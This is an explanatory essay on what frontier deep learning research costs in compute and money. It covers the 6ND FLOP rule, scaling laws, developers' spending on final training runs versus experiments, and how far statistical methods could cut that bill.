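# The compute cost of frontier deep learning research, and how far statistics can reduce it

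## How a training run is measured and priced

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit, or train, a very large mathematical function called a neural network on examples. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose behavior depends on N adjustable numbers, called parameters. The networks behind chatbots and coding assistants are language models, which learn to predict text. Frontier models are those trained with the most computing power of their time, usually the top ten or so at release. The largest companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing to develop them, mostly for experiments. Statistics, the study of how to learn from limited and noisy data, offers ways to run fewer or smaller experiments. How much these methods save depends on what a training run costs.

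A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. D stands for the number of tokens used in training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over many positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

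Training begins with random parameters and lowers the loss in steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient on a batch of text. The gradient is a list showing, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The computer then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the new parameters as the old ones minus the gradient times η, the learning rate. A standard run by Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, each on about half a million tokens.

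The learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers are hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before training starts. A poor choice can waste a whole run, so developers first do small pilot runs to learn how to set up a larger one. The final loss also depends slightly on the seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) therefore defines the loss for a given model size and amount of data as an average over the randomness of training. A single run gives only an estimate of that average, and developers can usually afford only one run for the largest models.

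### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products. For one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters.

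The backward pass calculates the gradient, working from the last layer to the first. Every layer requires two results. One is how the loss changes with the layer's parameters, which the update needs. The other is how the loss changes with the layer's inputs, without which the calculation cannot continue to the layer before it. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, sets out. The backward pass therefore costs 4N, the two passes together 6N per token, and a run over D tokens

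C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in 2020 and researchers still do.

The 6ND rule leaves out part of the compute for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones in the same text. This part depends on the length of the text and not on the number of parameters. *CWM* puts the extra compute per token at 6 × text length × width × number of layers, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token inside a layer. In a model of standard proportions, the ratio of this extra compute to 6N is the text length divided by 12 times the width. With a width of 8,192, texts of 2,048 tokens add 2% to the 6ND estimate, while texts of 131,072 tokens add 133%, so 6ND captures less than half of the total.

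The 6ND rule works well for the short texts used in most basic training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored the attention term because it usually made up less than 10% of total compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 1% below and 10% above 6ND.

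The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter once for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those count toward N. Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of looped models, starts from the same 2 and 4 FLOP and then counts the passes. Like earlier scaling studies, it leaves out the arithmetic of the parameter updates.

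### From FLOP to dollars

A chip's maker states its peak speed, but no training run reaches it. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break down. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, convert FLOP to money this way:

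cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 turns seconds into hours, so everything before the last multiplication is a number of chip-hours.

Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, and the H800 variant that Denain and Wu assume, peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilization, one chip performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. A run of Chinchilla's size would therefore need about 660,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.3 million at $2 an hour. A thousand chips would finish it in four weeks.

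The FLOP count is the most certain part of this estimate. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The run costs about $0.7 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 an hour, compared with $3.3 million at 15% and $3.00, nearly five times as much for the same arithmetic. Utilization and price are unlikely to both be at these extremes. Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles, so if price and utilization vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the cost is between $0.9 million and $2.6 million.

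Using 8-bit arithmetic would cut the price by a third at equal utilization, since Denain and Wu put the chip's peak in that format at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, raises the price because the model spends much of that stage generating text, and utilization drops well below the range for ordinary training.

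Rental prices also change over time. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. At those rates, the same example run would have cost 38% more after five months. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the run would cost $1.8 million and $2.3 million, respectively. For this reason, comparisons of research methods usually count FLOP, and dollar figures mean little without a date and a type of contract.

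### Rent, depreciation and full development cost

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones appear. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) charges a run for the value its chips lose during the run, plus electricity. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value a year, in line with how quickly newer chips have improved in speed per dollar. Suppose that a chip, with its share of the server and the network, is worth $40,000 when the example run begins. It then loses $1.47 of value an hour, and the run costs about $970,000 before electricity. Across the frontier models in the study, the chips themselves averaged 44% of the cost by this method and electricity 9%. Servers and networking made up nearly all the rest.

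*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary by the same team, notes that pricing by cloud rental is simpler than pricing by depreciation, because one hourly rate already covers energy and networking. Rental pricing also gives costs about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues regard these as overestimates for frontier models, because their developers mostly own their hardware or negotiate private terms. The two methods give similar growth rates since 2016, about 2.4 times a year by depreciation and 2.5 times by rental. Either method is therefore adequate for measuring the trend, but a quoted price for a single model should state which method was used.

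Both figures cover only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce a released model. Research compute covers much more, including experiments, data generation and models that are never released. For four models, Cottier and colleagues estimated a full development cost that includes experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and the pay of researchers and engineers. Staff pay, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%. The estimate is weakest on experiments, because the study assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and later company disclosures point to a larger multiple.

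These answers differ widely for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its final run cost about $40 million in depreciation and energy. Depreciation over its whole development came to $90 million. Buying the hardware cost $800 million, which a newcomer that couldn't rent chips would have to raise.

A team that rents chips by the hour saves money if it cancels a tenth of its runs, but a company that owns its chips or has signed a year-long contract only gains free hours on machines it has already paid for. The cost per FLOP also varies. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people look for bugs. An experiment at half the utilization of a final run costs twice as much per FLOP.

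### Why each further improvement costs more

What the money buys is a lower loss, and here researchers have found a regular pattern. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. The version that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways. The term A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from pilot runs, and their values are specific to a particular kind of model and body of text. Lavie and colleagues warn that the exponents can change with how developers prepare the data, and that even the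 form of the equation may be partly an artifact of the fitting.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected an error in the original fit and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the example model has a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075, so its predicted loss is 1.974. More data alone could not bring this model's loss below 1.899, because the size penalty would remain.

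Progress is expensive because the exponents are small. Halving the size penalty takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Under the 6ND rule these factors multiply, so halving the gap between the model and the perfect predictor takes about 49 times the compute. This would raise the cost of the example run from $1.3 million to about $65 million. The table shows the same pattern in smaller steps, doubling both parameters and tokens in each row, at 25% utilization and $2 an hour.

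| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Predicted loss | Extra cost per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | $1.3 million | 1.974 | |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million | 1.940 | $1.2 million |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | $21 million | 1.913 | $5.9 million |
| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $85 million | 1.892 | $30 million |

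Each doubling makes it about five times as expensive to reduce the loss by another 0.01. All four rows are extrapolations, because the pilot runs used to fit the formula went only slightly past 16 billion parameters.

A reduction of a few hundredths in loss can be worth paying for. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, used about as much compute as Chinchilla, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for it, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Chinchilla beat it by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. The whole difference in predicted loss came from dividing the same budget better between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it is optimal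 only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

### What statistical methods could save

The Chinchilla result came from pilot runs, which are one of the costs that better statistics could reduce. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is half a percent of Chinchilla's compute, or about $7,000 a run at the example's prices. A developer needs many such runs and must also search for good hyperparameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* used about as much compute for that search as for the scaling-law experiment. A better plan for the pilot runs reduces their number or size but doesn't change the cost of the final run.

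Saving training data is different from saving compute. Data efficiency describes how little data a method needs to reach a given loss. Under the 6ND rule, fewer tokens also mean less compute, but only if the model trains on each token once. A developer who halves the collection of text and trains on it four times processes twice as many tokens as before and pays for twice the compute. That can still be a sensible trade where good text is scarce and chips are plentiful.

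The usual measure of savings in training compute is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. With a gain of 2, the new method would reach the example run's loss for about $660,000. If the original budget were instead spent on training a better model with the new method, the predicted loss would fall by about 0.018.

Researchers then need additional compute for evaluation, to establish that a difference of 0.018 isn't due to the choice of random seed. Answering test questions takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token, but a developer may test hundreds of model versions on thousands of questions. Repeating the training takes far more compute. Comparing two methods with three seeds each requires six training runs, instead of the two needed with one seed per method.

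## How much frontier developers spend and on what

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 frontier models, counting hardware depreciation and energy. They found that costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Because growth compounds, small differences in this rate produce large differences in projected cost. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023. After four years of growth at 2.4 times a year, a run in early 2027 would cost $1.3 billion, compared with $640 million at a rate of 2.0 and $3.7 billion at 3.1. Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

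Training compute grew faster than its cost because chips improved, so each dollar bought more FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010.

The cost series stops in mid-2024, but a later estimate for OpenAI allows a rough check. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs in OpenAI's 2024 spending, including the one for GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. If costs kept growing at the trend rate for two years after GPT-4, a single run would cost about $230 million based on hardware depreciation, or roughly twice that at rental prices. Rental prices suit OpenAI better because it owns very little of the hardware it uses, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimate is therefore compatible with the trend, but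 a total for several models can't confirm the cost of any one model's run.

The most recent figures cover whole companies instead of single training runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals have grown faster than 2.4 times a year, but they include the cost of running models for customers, so they are a poor guide to the price of a training run.

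### Final runs are the smaller part of research compute

Companies rarely publish their total spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated OpenAI's in 2024, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Most of the two developers' models are public, so the cost of the final training runs could be worked out separately and compared with the total.

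| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Developers pay for a model's development months before its release, so the comparison needs a rule for matching spending to models. Denain and Wu assumed a delay of one quarter. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025, and shifted Z.ai's window in the same way. If a company's spending triples every year, moving the window by one quarter changes the total by about a third.

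For each released model, Denain and Wu took the training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the cost formula. They included the basic training and the later stages. When a developer released a model and then a refined version of it, they counted the shared training only once.

Neither company disclosed its utilization or its price per chip-hour, so the study used a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of its 50,000 rounds drew a random utilization and price from plausible ranges, plus a random FLOP count for any model whose compute was uncertain, and calculated the total. The spread of these totals gives the error bars. Within a round, all models shared one price, and all training of the same type shared one utilization. Separate draws for each model would have let overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, which would be wrong if the true price were high for all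 of them.

The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because the study's main text assumes 5% to 20% utilization for this stage and its appendix assumes 1% to 10%. If we take the geometric mean of each range, the stage costs about three times as much under the appendix's assumption.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. A large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because it removes the Hailuo training runs but leaves the Hailuo experiments in the research total. The estimate of the final runs' share for Z.ai is probably too high, because the company's reported spending covers computing services it bought from others but omits hardware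 it owned, which understates the total.

Despite these problems, the main finding is fairly secure, because final runs would still take less than half of research compute at all three companies even if they cost twice the central estimate.

These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are different, because a dollar spent on experiments buys less arithmetic. If experiments at OpenAI ran at half the utilization of final runs, final runs would account for 9.6% of the dollars but about 17.5% of the FLOP. The share of dollars is the right one for estimating how much money a method saves, while the share of FLOP is better suited to comparing the computation that went into a released model with everything that preceded it.

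### What company accounts show

Research compute is only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI divided three companies' operating expenses, including pay in shares, into broad categories.

| Company and period | Research compute | Other compute, mainly serving customers | Staff and all other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax (January to September 2025) | 45% | 12% | 43% |
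| Z.ai (January to June 2025) | 59% | 3% | 38% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from stock exchange documents, while those for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025. Anthropic's later accounts support these projections. The press reports implied 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion and total compute spending of $6.8 billion. According to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, the company's filing gives 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months. The projected total would leave about $2.4 billion for the final quarter, which is plausible because the company's costs were rising quickly.

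Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. It reported $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the expense went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Research therefore took at least $4.5 billion in six months, more than the $4.1 billion that press reports gave for all of 2025.

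Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. That was 56% of its operating expenses, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts at $17.5 billion. Part of the increase came from higher prices. The amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. The short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments." About half of the quarter's compute bill was thus at these higher rates, and Anthropic's use of chips must have grown less than its spending.

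Serving customers takes a growing share of compute at successful companies. According to Epoch AI, research took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and about half in 2025. OpenAI's research spending still rose, from $5 billion in 2024 to more than $8 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is an estimate. It is half of OpenAI's compute spending that year, which was about $17 billion if the $50 billion planned for 2026 is triple the 2025 budget.

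### What a saving is worth

The split between final runs and everything else determines how much a more efficient method can save. A method that makes one activity k times cheaper leaves 1/k of its cost, so the saving as a fraction of the whole bill is

saving = share of the bill × (1 − 1/k)

Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole.

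On OpenAI's 2024 figures, final runs took about 10% of research compute. Halving their cost would have saved 5% of the total, or about $250 million, and even eliminating it would have saved only 10%. Halving the cost of everything else would have saved 45%, or $2.25 billion. Cutting the cost of that other work by only about 6% would have saved as much as halving the cost of final runs.

| Company | Saving from halving final runs | Saving from halving everything else |
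|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 45% |
| MiniMax | 11% | 39% |
| Z.ai | 6% | 44% |

The formula also limits how much a developer should pay for a cheaper final run. If OpenAI had spent an extra $250 million on pilot runs in 2024 to find settings that halved the cost of its final runs, it would have saved nothing overall. The extra pilot runs could still have been worthwhile if the company had kept its final budget unchanged and used it to train better models.

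Many methods affect more than one part of the bill. A training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 halves the cost of final runs and of any experiment that trains a model to a given loss. But a technique for comparing models on fewer test questions saves nothing on training. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing what share of the bill the technique affects.

For most techniques, the share of research compute they affect is unknown, because no public source divides "everything else" into pilot runs, data generation, evaluation, failed jobs and unreleased models. If pilot runs took 10% of research compute, halving their cost would save 5%, or $250 million on OpenAI's 2024 budget. If they took 50%, it would save 25%, or $1.25 billion. The 45% in the table is the saving from halving the cost of all the other work at once, which no single statistical method does.

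The savings are even smaller as a share of a company's total expenses. If Anthropic had divided its research compute in 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024, halving all of that compute except final runs would have cut its operating expenses by about 19%. This assumes the company keeps the savings, but it may well spend them on more experiments.

### Why developers accept the expense

Developers pay these sums because more compute has so far produced better models, and better models have brought in revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI to the growth of compute. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). A research bill of several billion dollars can look modest next to that growth. According to Sacra's account of the filing,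 Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, although the company recorded an operating loss over the same period.

Competition adds to the pressure to spend. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 letter that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, and Anthropic soon afterwards committed more than $100 billion over ten years to capacity from Amazon. Anthropic also plans to use its models to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer that believes this has a strong reason to favor research spending, since falling behind would hurt it much more than a few wasted experiments would.

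Some of this spending may not pay off for the leading developers. Research results spread through publications, rumors and the models themselves, so other companies benefit from expensive experiments they didn't pay for. Denain and Wu point out that followers should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai, also a follower, has a share close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so we can't tell from them how much of the leaders' research others get cheaply.

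The other risk is that revenue stops growing while the bills continue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion by November 2026, nearly all for computing. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts had already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

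### How far universities and public computing have fallen behind

Few organizations outside industry can take part in research at this scale. In 2019, the fastest AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025, the fastest was Colossus, owned by the company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion. In Pilz and colleagues' data on about 500 AI supercomputers, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share, which includes governments and universities, fell below 20%.

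The performance of the leading public computing systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year over this period, compared with 2.7 for the leading company systems. Over six years, that difference increases the ratio of company to public performance about eightfold.

These shares come from a dataset that covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues consider the overall distribution broadly representative, but they note that Google publishes little about its own chips, and missing corporate systems would make industry's true share higher. The study also excludes any system that, when it started operating, had less than 1% of the performance of the fastest system at the time. By March 2025 a new cluster needed roughly 2,000 H100 chips to count, so many university clusters would not appear in the data. Ownership is also an imperfect guide to use, because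 academics with enough money can rent chips from cloud companies.

Running a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips for a year would cost about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization, the cluster could complete about 13 training runs of Chinchilla's size. OpenAI spent nearly 300 times the cluster's cost on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips for research and customers together, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.2 million. xAI, which had the least of the five leading developers in the estimate, had the equivalent of about 615,000.

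A university team with a fixed allocation of chips can study twice as many questions if it uses a method that needs half as many runs. The team can test such a method on models of Chinchilla's size or smaller, but can't check whether the savings persist in the much larger runs that frontier developers pay for.

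## Choosing between a flexible model and a more structured one

Before planning pilot runs, a developer must choose between a structured model and a flexible one. Statisticians have long had a reason to prefer structured models, which build in knowledge about the problem. If that knowledge is correct, the model has less to learn, so it needs less data and computing. Flexible models assume little and learn nearly everything from examples. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice with X-rays. Suppose that 100 details of an image determine whether it shows cancer. Radiologists could name the details they consider important, and a structured model would examine only those. A flexible model would test a much larger pool of candidates, which takes more data and computing, but it can pick up details the radiologists missed.

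### Why accuracy is expensive

Errors shrink slowly as data accumulate because random errors cancel only partly. If each measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ, the sum of n independent errors has standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the average error, σ/√n. Averaging four measurements therefore halves the typical error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Estimates of a model's parameters generally improve no faster than this, so making predictions k times more accurate takes at least k² times as much data.

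Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, combine this rule with a feature of the image models of the time. These models were overparameterized, meaning that they had more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, then the leading image classifier, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million labeled images. To stay overparameterized, a model must grow along with its data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so

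data ∝ k²

parameters ∝ data ∝ k²

compute ∝ parameters × data ∝ k⁴

Halving the error then takes 16 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that models are overparameterized, but language models don't fit that assumption. Chinchilla, for example, had 20 training tokens for every parameter. The fourth power still applies, because developers who keep to Chinchilla's ratio raise parameters and data together. In practice, language models do worse than this best case. Under the formula fitted to Chinchilla's pilot runs, halving the gap to a perfect predictor takes 49 times the compute, rather than 16.

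### What flexibility costs in a simulation

To compare kinds of models directly, Thompson and colleagues simulated a quantity that depends on 10 variables out of 1,000 candidates. They fitted four linear regressions, each of which predicts the quantity as a weighted sum of variables:

- an oracle regression on exactly the 10 right variables
- an expert regression on nine right variables and one irrelevant one
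- a flexible regression on all 1,000, fitted by ordinary least squares
- a penalized regression on all 1,000, fitted by the lasso, a method that adds a penalty for large weights and so sets most of them to zero

The penalized regression stands in for a neural network. Gradient descent acts like a penalty because it tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

The flexible regression needed 1,500 observations to match the accuracy that the oracle reached with 15. This ratio is what theory predicts, because the typical error of least squares is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of variables in the regression and n is the number of observations. With 100 times as many variables, least squares needs 100 times as much data. For the lasso, the corresponding expression is √(s log d / n), where s is the number of variables that matter, so searching among 1,000 candidates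 multiplies the data requirement by only about log 1,000, or 7. In the simulation the lasso needed 175 observations, about 12 times the oracle's number rather than 7, because the expression leaves out constant factors.

The penalty saves much less computing than data. Least squares takes roughly n × d² multiplications, which comes to 1,500 for the oracle and 1.5 billion for the flexible regression. The lasso makes many passes over all the variables, and a single pass over 175 observations takes 175,000 multiplications, more than 100 times the oracle's total.

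The expert regression improved quickly at first and then stopped, because it lacks one of the ten relevant variables. If the ten matter equally, a tenth of the variation stays unexplained however much data is added. With enough data, the penalized regression overtook it.

### From the fourth power to the ninth

Thompson and colleagues then examined 1,058 papers to find out how much compute improvements had taken in practice. Their main case was ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They plotted each model's error rate against its compute on logarithmic scales, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.11. Compute therefore grew as about the ninth power of performance (1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9), so halving the error took about 500 (2⁹) times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which means that halving the error could have taken between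 128 and about 15,000 times the compute.

Similarly, NASNet-A, from 2018, made half as many errors as AlexNet, from 2012, and used more than 1,000 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues attribute only a factor of six of that increase to better hardware, and the rest to using more processors or running them longer.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" suggests that the gap between the fourth power and the ninth may mean that much better algorithms remain undiscovered. But the two powers aren't directly comparable, because the ninth applies to the arithmetic for one pass through the network, while the fourth applies to a whole training run in which the data grow as well. The ImageNet line also mixes the effect of compute with other differences between the teams' models. Compute explained 43% of the variance in performance. Adding a time trend explained another 12% and implied that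 three years of better algorithms improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

Errors in the compute figures would also flatten the line and so raise the power. With a cruder measure of compute, based on hardware and training time, the power for ImageNet rose to about 14. For object detection, translation and recognizing names in text, it was around 50. At a power of 50, halving the error would take 10¹⁵ times the compute, which is more plausibly a sign of noisy data than a property of deep learning.

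### The ImageNet forecast and what happened

The best model in the 2020 study had an error rate of 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. If the trend over time in their 2021 article continued, the error rate would reach 5% in 2025.

The $100 billion figure depends on using the 14th power rather than the ninth. Going from 11.5% to 5% divides the error by 2.3, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 100,000, which matches the forecast increase. 2.3⁹ is only about 1,800, so from the same starting cost of roughly $1 million, the ninth power gives about $1.8 billion. An exponential curve, which fitted the data about as well, gives $10¹⁹. The figure also depends on chip prices. At the H100 prices used for the Chinchilla example, 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $22 billion.

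Models missed the 5% error mark on the original labels. In April 2026 the highest score on Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* leaderboard was 91%, an error of 9%, by CoCa, a model that Codesota's *The Benchmark that Changed Everything* dates to 2022. This doesn't confirm the cost forecast, because nobody spent close to $100 billion on the attempt, and the target had lost much of its meaning. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, were already reviewing the remaining mistakes by hand when the largest models passed 90%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) cites label errors in about 20% of the test images, and several kinds of object in 15% to 21% of them. A model could score 95% on such labels only by reproducing many of the annotators' mistakes. Leading models already exceed 95% on label sets that correct these problems.

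The team's estimate also changed. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reported that Gabriel Manso, a team member, associated New York City's monthly emissions in 2024 with an error of 3% instead of 5%, citing estimates from 2022. If compute rises with the ninth power of the improvement in error, a 3% error takes about 100 times the compute of a 5% error, so the estimated emissions for a given error had fallen by roughly that factor.

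Diminishing returns are well established. *The Hidden Joules* (2025) measured the energy that 1,200 ImageNet models use to classify images and found that accuracy gains fall steeply as energy use rises. The weak point of Thompson and colleagues' forecast was its assumption that rising costs would force researchers either to find cheaper methods or to give up. As an early sign of this, they noted that OpenAI left a known mistake in GPT-3 because retraining the model, at more than $4 million, cost too much. By 2024, OpenAI was spending over a thousand times that amount a year on research compute.

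### The case for flexibility

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who built expert knowledge into AI systems have repeatedly lost to those who used more computing. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, where the successful programs also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

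Sutton's explanation is that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing becomes exponentially cheaper, and within slightly more time than a typical project takes, a general method that can use the extra compute outperforms one that relies on built-in knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps early on, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that make additional compute harder to use.

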